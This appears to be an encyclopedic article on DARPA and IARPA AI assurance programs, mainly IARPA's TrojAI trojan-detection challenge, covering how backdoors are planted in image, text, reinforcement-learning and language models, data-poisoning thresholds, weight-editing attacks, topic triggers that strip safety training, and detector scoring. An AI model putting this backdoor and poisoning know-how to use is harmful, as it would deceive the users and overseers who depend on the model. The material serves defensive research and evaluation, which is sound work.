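# DARPA and IARPA programs on AI robustness, assurance and trojan detection

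## The agencies, the programs and the problems they address

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are U.S. government agencies that fund research. DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which official pages from 2026 call the Department of War. IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Both pay universities, companies and laboratories to work for a few years toward a goal the agency sets.

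Since 2019, DARPA and IARPA have funded programs on whether people can rely on AI systems, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. GARD and SABER deal with attacks on AI, and TrojAI deals with sabotage hidden inside a trained model. AIQ and ANSR are about guarantees of what a system will do. The AI Cyber Challenge was an open competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. AI Forge, the newest program, is meant to fund university teams working to understand AI systems, control them and harden them against attack.

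### The two agencies

The US government created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Union's first Sputnik satellite, and the agency's money later went into stealth aircraft, GPS and the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In 2021 DARPA had about 100 program managers and a budget of $3.5 billion. It runs no laboratories. Companies did 62% of its research in fiscal year 2020, and universities did 18%.

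IARPA came later and copied DARPA's model. IARPA's *About Us* explains that it passes research results to the intelligence agencies, which decide how to use them. IARPA does not deploy technology itself. Its budget is harder to state because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives only the $81.9 billion request for the whole National Intelligence Program and leaves the breakdown to a classified annex.

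As of late 2026, both agencies have changed somewhat since most of these programs began. In May 2026 DARPA renamed two of its six technical offices (DARPA, 2026). The Information Innovation Office returned to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, and the Microsystems Technology Office became the Multi X Office. A 2023 document and a 2026 one may therefore use different names for the same office. The other four offices cover biological technologies, defense sciences, strategic technology and tactical technology, according to *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk by the manager of AI Forge (Marge, 2026).

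In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that her office, which oversees IARPA, would cut its budget by more than $700 million a year, as the Associated Press reported in *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*. IARPA, which began funding research on hidden sabotage in 2019, is now also looking for finished defenses. In July 2026 IARPA (2026) opened a "Solutions Marketplace", where intelligence agencies can find and buy products that companies have already developed. Cyber and AI security is one of its topics, and the trade outlet ExecutiveGov lists detectors of tampered training data among the products it seeks. IARPA has also announced five new research programs under its current director, though on subjects such as geospatial imagery and circuit design.

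### How a program runs

A program starts with a program manager, a scientist or engineer on a short appointment, typically under five years according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, described the process in a Statecraft interview, *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The manager develops an idea and pitches it to the agency's leaders. If they agree, the manager gets a budget and publishes a solicitation, a public call for proposals that divides the problem into technical areas. Universities and companies bid, the manager chooses among the bids, and the office's leaders approve the choice.

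The winning bidders are called the program's performers. Several of them often attack the same problem by different methods, and a separate test and evaluation team compares their results. In one of Elliott's programs, on AI that could coach small human teams, a single group built the virtual test environment, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations. The evaluation team is separate because a performer that designed its own tests could drift, even in good faith, toward questions that suited its method.

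IARPA puts unusual weight on testing. IARPA (2017) listed independent testing among the defining features of its programs, and IARPA's *Our Program Managers* makes the test criteria part of the manager's job from the start. Jason Matheny, then the agency's director, said in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that testing and evaluation took a quarter of the budget.

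IARPA's *TrojAI* lists a briefing for possible bidders in February 2019, the solicitation in May and a July deadline for proposals. Four organizations led the program's research: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Four others did the testing, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

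Work then proceeds in phases. The manager sets milestones before the program begins, and continued funding depends on progress toward them. Supervision is close, with Elliott describing working calls five times a week and meetings every six months that brought together as many as 200 people. Programs last three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, after which the agency moves its resources elsewhere. The people move on too, and may no longer be available to answer questions about their work. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that such turnover leads DARPA to pay for the same work twice. A finished program is therefore useful to outsiders mainly for the data, code and papers its participants published.

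DARPA and IARPA programs differ from ordinary research grants in who sets the question and who can stop the work. The legal form of the award doesn't reliably distinguish them. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* solicitation, open until June 2027, allows grants as well as procurement contracts, and IARPA has used both, along with prize contests. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal source of research grants, officials generally inherit existing programs, must send proposals to panels of outside experts, and choose mostly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager invents the program, may ignore peer review, and can propose to end a project that is failing. A researcher with an ordinary grant mostly pursues their own question and reports what they find, while a performer works on the manager's question, on a schedule, and someone else scores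 the result.

AI moves so fast that a plan with goals fixed in 2019 can be outdated by 2023. Elliott had put perhaps $10 million to $12 million over four years into one effort to extract causal knowledge from text with older language-processing methods. When large language models arrived, he replaced those methods with a lightly retrained language model, which worked as well on the first attempt, and in some cases much better. He counts this as a technical failure because he had not seen the change coming. AI Forge partly addresses this problem with six-month project cycles, which Marge contrasts with multi-year procurement.

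### Adversarial examples, trojans and assurance

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong, without tampering with the model itself. The change may be too faint for a person to see, such as tiny shifts in the brightness of many pixels, or it may be in plain view, such as a printed patch. A patch with the right pattern, placed in front of a camera, can make an object detector, which finds and labels things in a picture, report something that is not there. DARPA's *GARD* describes APRICOT, a dataset that researchers in the GARD program released for studying how well such patches work in the physical world.

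A *trojan*, also called a backdoor, is behavior hidden in a trained model that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase, a concept or a situation. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker who could influence its training might teach it to label anyone with a certain military patch a civilian. The classifier works properly on pictures without the patch, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the trojan. For the attack to be useful, the attacker should be able to control when the trigger appears, and the trigger should be rare in normal use so that users don't notice the errors.

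The attacker needs access to the training process and can get it in several ways. Developers collect public datasets that are too large to inspect fully. They also download models published by strangers and adapt them to new tasks, which is called transfer learning. A trojan in the original model may survive the adaptation.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence that can be inspected, that a system will behave as required. A good test score is only part of it. If a language model that answers questions about field reports gets 950 of 1,000 test questions right, and those questions are a random sample of a larger pool, its accuracy on that pool is between about 93.6% and 96.4%, with 95% confidence. That estimate doesn't apply to the same questions in different words, or to reports from a new region. DARPA's *AIQ* program criticizes current practice for this limitation, comparing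 it to giving AI systems the quizzes we give people, and argues that there is no reason to expect the same answers after even simple rewording. For assurance, a buyer would want a stated range of conditions, a claim about performance within that range, and evidence for the claim that an outsider could check.

### One stop sign, two causes

An adversarial example and a trojan can look the same from the outside. For example, a car's software might classify thousands of stop signs correctly, then classify one with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

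Let *x* be a picture of a stop sign, and let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be the label that the classifier gives it, where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that training has set. In the adversarial case the attacker takes *θ* as it is. They search for an alteration *δ*, which must fit within the area of a sticker, such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) = "speed limit".

The weakness was there already, as a by-product of ordinary training, and the attacker designed a sticker to exploit it.

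In the trojan case the sticker comes first. The attacker picks a design *t*, perhaps a plain yellow square, and slips pictures of stop signs with yellow squares into the training data under the label "speed limit". Training on this data produces different parameters, *θ*′. Now *f*(*x*; *θ*′) is correct for ordinary pictures, while

*f*(*x* with *t* added; *θ*′) = "speed limit".

The car's log would record a stop sign, a sticker and a wrong label in both cases. An investigator could examine the sticker itself. Adversarial patterns come out of a search for weak points and tend to look odd and busy, whereas a trojan's trigger can be almost anything, so a plain yellow square that works every time suggests a trojan. The investigator could also train a second classifier from scratch on trusted data. This classifier shouldn't contain the trojan, so the yellow square should have no effect on it.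 An adversarial sticker will often fool the second classifier too, because models that learn from similar data tend to share weaknesses.

Neither clue is conclusive. Adversarial stickers do not always transfer from one model to another, and ordinary training can give a model a weakness that behaves just like a trojan even though no attacker planted it. Researchers call such a weakness a natural trojan.

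The cause matters because the remedies differ. If the model has a trojan, its owner should replace or repair it and find out who had access to the data. If the sticker is an adversarial example, a new model trained the same way will probably have much the same problem, so the owner needs a different training method or a check on the inputs. A trojan is in the parameters before anyone uses the model, so an inspector can in principle find it before the car leaves the factory. But nearly every ordinary image classifier has adversarial weaknesses, and an inspector looking for a trigger may find one of those instead.

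### The programs side by side

The seven programs approach these problems with very different kinds of evidence.

| Program | Agency | Dates | Question | Kind of evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) | DARPA | From 2019 | Can defenses hold against broad classes of adversarial examples? | Attacks on proposed defenses in shared test scenarios | Finished; tools public |
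| TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) | IARPA | From 2019 | Can software detect a trojan in a finished model? | Hidden test sets of clean and trojaned models | Finished; final report public |
| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | DARPA | From 2022 | Are systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules easier to trust? | Simulated missions | Late in its term |
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Can AI find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help? | Open competition with prizes | Finished |
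| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | DARPA | From 2024 | Can mathematics guarantee when an AI system will show a capability? | Theorems and measurements | Under way |
| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | DARPA | From 2025 | Do known attacks on AI work against military systems in realistic conditions? | Field exercises by an attacking team | Under way |
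| AI Forge | DARPA with NSF | From 2026 | Can university teams make advanced AI easier to understand, control and defend? | University projects in six-month cycles | First set of challenges chosen |

The status entries for ANSR, AIQ and SABER are based partly on the usual program length of three to five years. At that length, ANSR would be near its end and the other two would run into 2027 or beyond.

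A theorem covers all the cases that meet its assumptions, and only those, and it leaves out field conditions such as dust, glare and vibration. A field exercise includes these conditions but covers only one vehicle on a particular day. DARPA created SABER to address the lack of evidence from the field. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown as early as 2014 how to manipulate an AI system through its inputs, but nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the real risk to battlefield systems was largely unknown. SABER's team is to test autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

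Unlike the other programs, AI Forge addresses problems chosen jointly by representatives of AI companies and chief AI officers from defense and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), they agreed on 15 research challenges, which the organizers plan to revise every six months. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with the program.

IARPA has its own, smaller program on language models, *BENGAL* (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which begins in 2026 and runs for two years. It addresses false or ungrounded answers, leaks of sensitive information and the use of poisoned or unreliable sources. Los Alamos National Laboratory is among its testers. IARPA published a draft plan, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), in October 2023 and closed the call for proposals in February 2024, so the models that bidders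 had in mind were well out of date before the work began.

A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee sent to the full Senate in August 2026 would require IARPA to study what happens when hostile AI systems interact with those of the intelligence agencies, and how the agencies' own use of AI might contribute to unintended escalation.

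## How TrojAI built and scored its tests, from image classifiers to language models

TrojAI started from the position of an organization that has bought a finished model from an outside company or downloaded one. The organization can run the model and read its parameters, but it can't see the training data and had no control over the training. Before using the model, it wants software that examines the model and estimates how likely it is to contain a trojan.

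A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and what a defender can see. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that TrojAI chose this one because many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories. The program did little work on searching datasets for poisoned examples, because the buyer has no dataset to search. It also set aside trojans built into a network's architecture, for instance through a tampered layer. Most models follow well-known published designs, so a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published version and ask the seller to justify any difference. A trojan in the parameters is harder to spot, because nobody can tell what millions of numbers do by reading them.

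Someone other than the seller could download a popular model, *fine-tune* it (train it further on a small set of examples) to add a trojan, and upload it under a similar name. Researchers tried a version of this in a demonstration called PoisonGPT.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

For years researchers measured the amount of poisoned data needed to plant a trojan as a share of the training data. Reese and colleagues review several such results for language models. Poisoning 0.1% of the text in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive the later stages of training. An attack that only made the model useless survived at 0.001%. An attack on the human ratings that developers use to make models helpful and safe needed to poison about 5% of them.

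*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attacker does not need to plant more text as the training set grows, because success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. To each training set they added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the training data.

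Almost anyone can write 250 web pages, and although getting them into a training set takes more luck, there are known ways to do it. Parts of some large datasets are hosted on expired web domains, and the security researcher Will Pearce pointed out in 2023 that an attacker could buy such a domain and change what developers download from it. The 2025 experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior. It did not show whether the same number of documents would plant something subtler, such as a habit of writing insecure code, or would work on much larger models.

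The attack in TrojAI's threat model appears to take few resources, but Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not turning up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is weak evidence that no such attacks exist, since the detectors miss some trojans even in tests. People have uploaded models that run harmful code on the user's computer, but these are ordinary malware distributed in model files, with no hidden trigger.

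The program had no real trojans to study, so it had to make its own. The test and evaluation team built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of which contained trojans. It did not use another 28,235 models, which were either surplus or not accurate enough.

### One round from start to finish

TrojAI ran as a series of challenge rounds, each with its own set of models. The first full round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. NIST, one of the program's testers, invented about 600 traffic signs and pasted them onto photographs of roads. Each classifier was trained to distinguish five of these signs. The team varied the viewing angle, weather and background so that the models would have to learn the signs themselves, and every model was more than 99% accurate.

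Half of the models also learned a trojan. The trigger was a single-color polygon with 3 to 12 sides, stuck on the sign. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the polygon covered about 6% of the sign in some models and about 20% in others. The team put triggers in roughly 10% or 50% of the images in the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to report. Much smaller shares later worked on language models.

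The team then divided the models into three sets:

- The *training set* of 1,000 models was public, and came with the answers. Performers used it to build their detectors.
- The *test set* of 100 models stayed on NIST's computers. The public leaderboard showed how well each detector did on it.
- The *holdout set*, another 100 models, also stayed at NIST. The team used it to check whether good test scores were real.

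Performers submitted the detector itself, packaged in a *container*, a single file that bundles a program with all the software it needs. NIST's *Submission* explains that each container waits in a queue, then runs on a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector receives one model at a time and must return its estimated probability that the model is trojaned. If it crashes or runs out of time, NIST enters 0.5. NIST also suppresses the detector's logs during the real test, because they could be used to leak information about the hidden models. A smaller server, which holds only a few public models, lets teams find bugs before they submit.

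TrojAI did not send performers the test models, though that would have been simpler. Reese and colleagues explain that it would have let people study difficult cases by hand, and the program wanted software that works without its developers present. Sealed testing was harder for the performers, because their research code often depended on someone watching it. In later rounds, NIST also required a mode in which the detector relearns its settings from a new collection of models, so that other people could use it after the program ended.

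Teams could learn about the hidden test set from their scores, because they could submit roughly every 12 hours and adjust their detectors between attempts. After enough attempts, a detector could fit the peculiarities of the 100 models in that set without getting better at finding trojans. The program's target was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. In August 2020, the organizers checked for overfitting by running the containers that had met this target on the test set against the holdout set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reports the results.

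| Team | Cross-entropy on holdout | ROC-AUC on holdout |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch (better of two containers) | 0.225 | 0.971 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.895 |

The organizers concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted, which seems fair for the top two. The other two teams had met the target on the test set but missed it here. Their margins of error were about 0.12, so chance could explain the misses.

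NIST also used the first round to test what makes a trojan hard to find. It systematically varied the network design, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned images, then compared detectors' scores across the groups. None of the three had a strong effect, although a large trigger, or one that appeared in half the images, might have been expected to make a trojan easier to find.

Building thousands of models automatically introduces errors. In this round, a software bug left four training models and two test models labeled "poisoned" even though they contained no trigger. A perfect detector would have been marked wrong on those two test models.

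### Why the score changed

The program first ranked detectors by *cross-entropy*, which rewards a detector for being right and punishes it for being confident and wrong. For each of *N* models, let *y* be 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and let *p* be the detector's probability of a trojan. The score is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ].

A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores ln 2, or about 0.693. The target in the first round was half of that.

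Suppose a detector examines ten models, five trojaned and five clean. It outputs 0.999 for each model it classifies as trojaned and 0.001 for each it classifies as clean. It classifies nine correctly but gives 0.999 to one clean model. Its developers then add a line of code that *clips* the outputs, raising any below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowering any above 0.95 to 0.95.

| | Before clipping | After clipping |
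|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each right answer | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Penalty for the wrong answer | 6.908 | 2.996 |
| Cross-entropy (average penalty) | 0.6917 | 0.3457 |
| Correct verdicts, with a cutoff of 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without clipping, the detector scores about the same as one that outputs 0.5 for every model. Clipping would have let it meet the first round's target without adding any information about the models or changing which ones it classifies as trojaned.

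Performers worked this out quickly. Reese and colleagues say that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities in this way, when the program wanted them to work on telling trojaned models from clean ones. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the detector orders 20 of the 25 such pairs correctly and ties on the 5 that include the misjudged clean model, so its ROC-AUC is 22.5 out of 25, or 0.90.

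The new measure, ROC-AUC, is less useful to a buyer, who must decide whether to use a single model based on one number from a detector. ROC-AUC doesn't provide a cutoff for that decision, and a detector can have an excellent ROC-AUC even when its probabilities mean very little.

Neither measure accounts for how rare trojans are outside the test. Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones. On a TrojAI test set, where half the models are trojaned, nine out of ten flags would be correct. Among 10,000 downloaded models of which 10 are trojaned, it would flag 9 trojaned models and 999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The detector would still narrow the search from 10,000 models to about 1,000, but someone would have to investigate all of those.

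### Harder pictures

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial trial. The table shows most of them, with counts from the final report and NIST's pages. The dates come from the dataset names and can differ from the launch dates by a month or two.

| Round | What the models do | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify road signs | 1,000 | 100 |
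| August 2020 | Classify road signs | 1,104 | 144 |
| December 2020 | Classify road signs | 1,008 | 288 |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 |
| May 2021 | Find names in a text | 192 | 384 |
| September 2021 | Find the answer to a question in a text | 120 | 360 |
| July 2022 | Find and label objects in pictures | 144 | 144 |
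| December 2022 | Recognize malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 |
| July 2023 | Cross a grid (LavaWorld) | 238 | 238 |
| August 2023 | Cross a randomly arranged grid | 222 | 296 |
| November 2023 | Recognize malicious Android apps | 120 | 120 |
| February 2024 | Recognize traffic from hijacked computers | 48 | 48 |
| April 2024 | Continue a text (language models) | 2 | 12 |
| August 2024 | Identify the tool used to pack malware | 120 | 462 |
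| September 2024 | Remember an object and find it again | 48 | 48 |
| October 2024 | Steer a simulated wheeled robot | 80 | 80 |
| October 2024 | Follow instructions (language models) | 11 | 136 |

The program began with images because researchers already had good tools for them. An image is a grid of numbers, and researchers can calculate how a small change in each number would affect the model's answer. This helps both attackers and people trying to reconstruct a trigger. Text is harder to analyze this way because it is made of separate words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts.

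In the second round, a trigger could also be a photo filter, such as one that gives a picture an old-fashioned brown tint. Many detectors looked for a small patch that had a large effect on the classifier's answer, but a filter changes the whole image, so there is no patch to find. The round was also much more varied, with more than 20 network designs and between 5 and 25 kinds of sign, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*.

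Detectors began flagging clean models in this round, often because they mistook an ordinary adversarial weakness for a trigger, and the problem never quite went away. Kulp-McDowall (2020) announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the program would move straight to a third round, partly because of concerns about false positives.

The third round kept the earlier design and added *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on deliberately altered images with the correct labels. This makes the model harder to fool with small changes, so a patch that still fools it is more likely to be a planted trigger. NIST varied the strength and method of this training to see how they affected detection, according to its *image-classification-dec2020*. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion persisted and that performers had to write filters to remove false alarms.

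To make it possible to tell whether a model had a trojan, the TrojAI team had to make its clean models unusually accurate and hard to fool. Ordinary clean models are often less accurate and easier to fool, so a detector may raise more false alarms on them than it did at NIST.

Triggers in the image rounds also became more selective. Some worked on only one kind of sign. For example, a red polygon made the model classify sign 2 as sign 3 but had no effect on other signs. To train this behavior, the team also put the polygon on other signs and kept their labels correct. Other triggers worked only in one part of the image or only in one color. A model could have up to four triggers with different effects. A candidate patch has no effect if a detector tests it on the wrong sign or in the wrong part of the image.

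Trojans could cause more kinds of error in object detectors than in image classifiers. A trigger could make the model detect an object that wasn't there, put an object in the wrong place, mislabel it or miss it. In one example, the model detects every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger patch.

### Text, malware and moving agents

In February 2021 the organizers moved to text (TrojAI, 2021, *Round5 is Now Live*). They wanted to know which ideas would carry over, since detectors built around patches could not be used there. A trigger was now a word or short phrase inserted in the input. A common idiom draws no attention, but innocent users will sometimes type it and set off the trojan. A string of random words makes such accidents unlikely, but a reader may notice it.

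The cybersecurity rounds tested whether trojans could be hidden in models that guard computers. The PDF round used very small networks, with two to seven layers. Software turned each file into 135 numbers, or features, such as its page count, and the network used those to classify the file. To plant a trojan, the team found the features that mattered most to a clean model, picked between 3 and 30 of them, and set them to particular values in some of the harmless files. The model learned to treat this combination as a sign that a file was harmless, so an attacker could disguise malware by giving it the same combination. The labels in the poisoned data were all correct, so a person checking them would have found nothing wrong. The team also threw out any combination that couldn't belong to a real PDF.

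For network traffic, the team treated the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28 grayscale image, so that image classifiers could classify the traffic. It reran the round a month later with randomized network addresses, because the models could otherwise learn to recognize addresses instead of malicious behavior.

The team deliberately made the Android round difficult. Reese and colleagues explain that before releasing it, the team tried existing detection methods on its own trojans. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing triggers, not far above guessing. In most rounds, however, the team planted trojans using a standard procedure and did not tune them against the detectors. A real attacker could download the same detectors and keep adjusting a trojan until they missed it.

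In 2023 the program turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model, here called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. In LavaWorld the agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step *t* of a maximum *T*, it earns

*R* = 1 − 0.9 *t*/*T*,

so a faster trip earns more. To plant a trojan, the team sometimes changed what the agent saw. It replaced the observation *o*, which is a grid of numbers, with *ao* + *b* for some fixed *a* and *b*, and rewarded the agent for walking into lava instead. After training, the agent goes to the goal under normal conditions and into the lava when its observations have this altered form.

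To use that trigger, an attacker must interfere with the signal between the agent's sensor and its network, which few attackers could do. The next round used an *in-distribution* trigger, meaning one that can occur in the agent's normal environment. The lava was now placed at random, and the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which seldom occurs by chance. An attacker only has to arrange the agent's surroundings to produce it. Because the pattern can occur naturally, a detector can't find it by looking for strange inputs.

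Two more rounds developed the idea in 2024. In one, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor, and has to choose the matching object at the end. The trigger is a pattern of colors on the walls. The agent can no longer see the pattern when it chooses, so the trojan works only if the agent remembers it. In the other round, a simulated robot drives toward a target and away from an obstacle while cubes move around it. If the cubes move into position beside or behind the robot, it heads for the obstacle. The team also tried and failed to get agents to develop a concealed betrayal without planting one.

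### Fewer examples, and a known starting point

Performers in the first rounds had a thousand or more models to learn from, each labeled clean or trojaned, which no buyer would have. With so many examples, a detector can also learn quirks of the process used to make them, and then fail on models from anywhere else. The team cut the training sets to push performers toward more general methods. The steepest drop came early, from 1,656 models in March 2021 to 48 in April for the same task. In some later rounds, performers got one clean model and one trojaned model. But the repeat of the network traffic round had 384 training models, up from 48.

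The team's other big decision was how to make each model, and it preferred to train from scratch, starting with random parameters. Two clean models trained this way can do the same job with very different parameters, so a detector that compares them picks up large differences unrelated to trojans.

Fine-tuning begins with an existing model. Let *θ*₀ be the parameters of the public model and *θ* those of the model the buyer receives. If the buyer knows which public model it came from, they can compute

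*θ* − *θ*₀

and examine only what changed. The changes are small, and if there is a trojan, it is somewhere among them. This made fine-tuned models much easier for detectors that analyze a model's weights. Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger did better on models trained from scratch, according to Reese and colleagues. The ranking of methods in a round therefore depended partly on how the team had made the models.

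Training from scratch became too expensive as models grew. The object detection rounds were among the first to start from public models, and every language-model round did. This is realistic, since many organizations also build on public models. It also lets defenders compare a suspect model with its starting point, but only if they know what that was, and a dishonest seller could name the wrong model or none at all. Clean fine-tuned models also differ from their starting point, so a difference alone doesn't prove there is a trojan.

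### Language models

The program could work on large language models only after Meta released the parameters of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The first round on such models, in April 2024, used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two training models, both trojaned, and 12 test models, half of them trojaned, but the final report gives 12 training models. NIST sent performers to a public repository for clean examples. Each detector had 30 minutes of computing time per model.

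Given a certain trigger phrase, the trojaned model produced a certain reply. These triggers turned out to be too easy to find. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A normal model can continue the word "mercury" in many ways, but the trojaned model had been fine-tuned on this phrase so often that it went straight on to "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore find the trigger by feeding the model single words and looking for unusually certain continuations.

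For the next rounds, the team kept fixed trigger phrases but changed their effect. It used another language model to write altered answers to thousands of questions, then fine-tuned models on both the original and altered versions. In one case, the trojaned model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It also made up new advertisements that suited the user's question and were not in its training data, so detectors no longer had a fixed reply to look for.

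NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the October 2024 detection round, which used models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a companion round, teams had to remove trojans instead of finding them. That round used models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* gives target attack success rates of about 50%, 80% and 95%. A trojan that works only half the time is less useful to an attacker but harder to detect, because a defender who tries the right phrase once may see nothing.

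An attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. Meng and colleagues had shown how to edit a single fact in a language model by changing its parameters directly. Their method, ROME, treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table. A pattern of activity *k* stands for the subject, and the layer's matrix *W* turns it into a pattern *v* that carries the fact. To change the fact, one finds the *v* that would make the model say something else, and then calculates a new matrix *W*′ such that

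*W*′*k* = *v*,

while disturbing other lookups as little as possible. Li and colleagues used the same idea to plant trojans, with a rare word as the subject and the attacker's chosen output as the fact. They needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the trojans often worked nearly every time in models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Grimes and colleagues, from one of the program's test teams, used a whole topic as the trigger. For example, any prompt about computer science could make a model drop its safety training, leaving no trigger phrase for a detector to reconstruct. TrojAI's own language-model rounds didn't test detectors on trojans like these, as they all planted trojans by fine-tuning and used particular words or phrases as triggers.

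They also tested few models. Language models make up 194 of the program's 19,264 models, about 1%. Twelve test models are too few to tell a good detector from a lucky one. With six clean and six trojaned, a detector that ranked them at random would get a ROC-AUC of 0.75 or better about one time in eleven, and teams could submit more than once. Even a detector that judged all 12 correctly could have a true accuracy as low as 74% on models of the same kind, at 95% confidence. The October 2024 detection round had 136 test models, and a perfect result there would have raised that lower bound above 97%.

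That still applies only to models made the same way. NIST's *Results* warns that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality.

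## Finding a trojan in a model's weights

Most of a neural network's parameters are *weights*, numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects the next. *Weight analysis* looks for a trojan in these numbers without running the model. It needs no sample pictures or texts, and a finished detector can usually check a model in seconds. Knowing what to look for is the hard part, because no single weight is suspicious by itself.

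### Why a trojan leaves traces

Planting a trojan changes the weights, and for one common kind of trojan it's possible to predict where the change will show. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked this out for the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has one row of weights, *W*ᵢ, for each class *i*. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features *z*, and the score for class *i* is *W*ᵢ*z*. In most designs the features can't be negative. Each training step changes the row as follows:

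*W*ᵢ ← *W*ᵢ + *η*(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*z*,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the picture's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the model gave that class, and *η* is the step size. The bracket is positive only when the label is *i*. The "stop" row therefore gains from the features of stop signs and loses from the features of every other sign.

Now suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of every class and labels them all "speed limit". The pictures keep most of their original features, so the "speed limit" row gains from the features of every class, and its average weight should end up unusually high. To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row and calculate

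*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

If the averages of five rows are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.05, *Q* is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. If the last average is 0.00 instead, *Q* is 0.33.

Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI. With a cutoff of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. The miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 9% is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in its table. Models with more poisoned training data tended to have a higher *Q*, so an attacker can make the trojan harder to find by poisoning less data, though this would probably make the trojan less reliable.

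The derivation assumes a trigger that works on every class. Many of TrojAI's triggers worked on only one kind of sign. With such a trigger, the target row gains from just one extra class and may not stand out.

### Statistics and singular values

Other teams calculated many numbers from each model and trained a second program to learn which of them differ between clean and trojaned models, instead of trying to predict the trace. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used simple statistics such as the smallest, largest and median weight, the spread, and several *norms*, which measure the overall size of a set of weights. Its detector could calculate these for a whole layer or for each *channel*, a slice of a layer. A change confined to one channel may not show up in the average for the layer.

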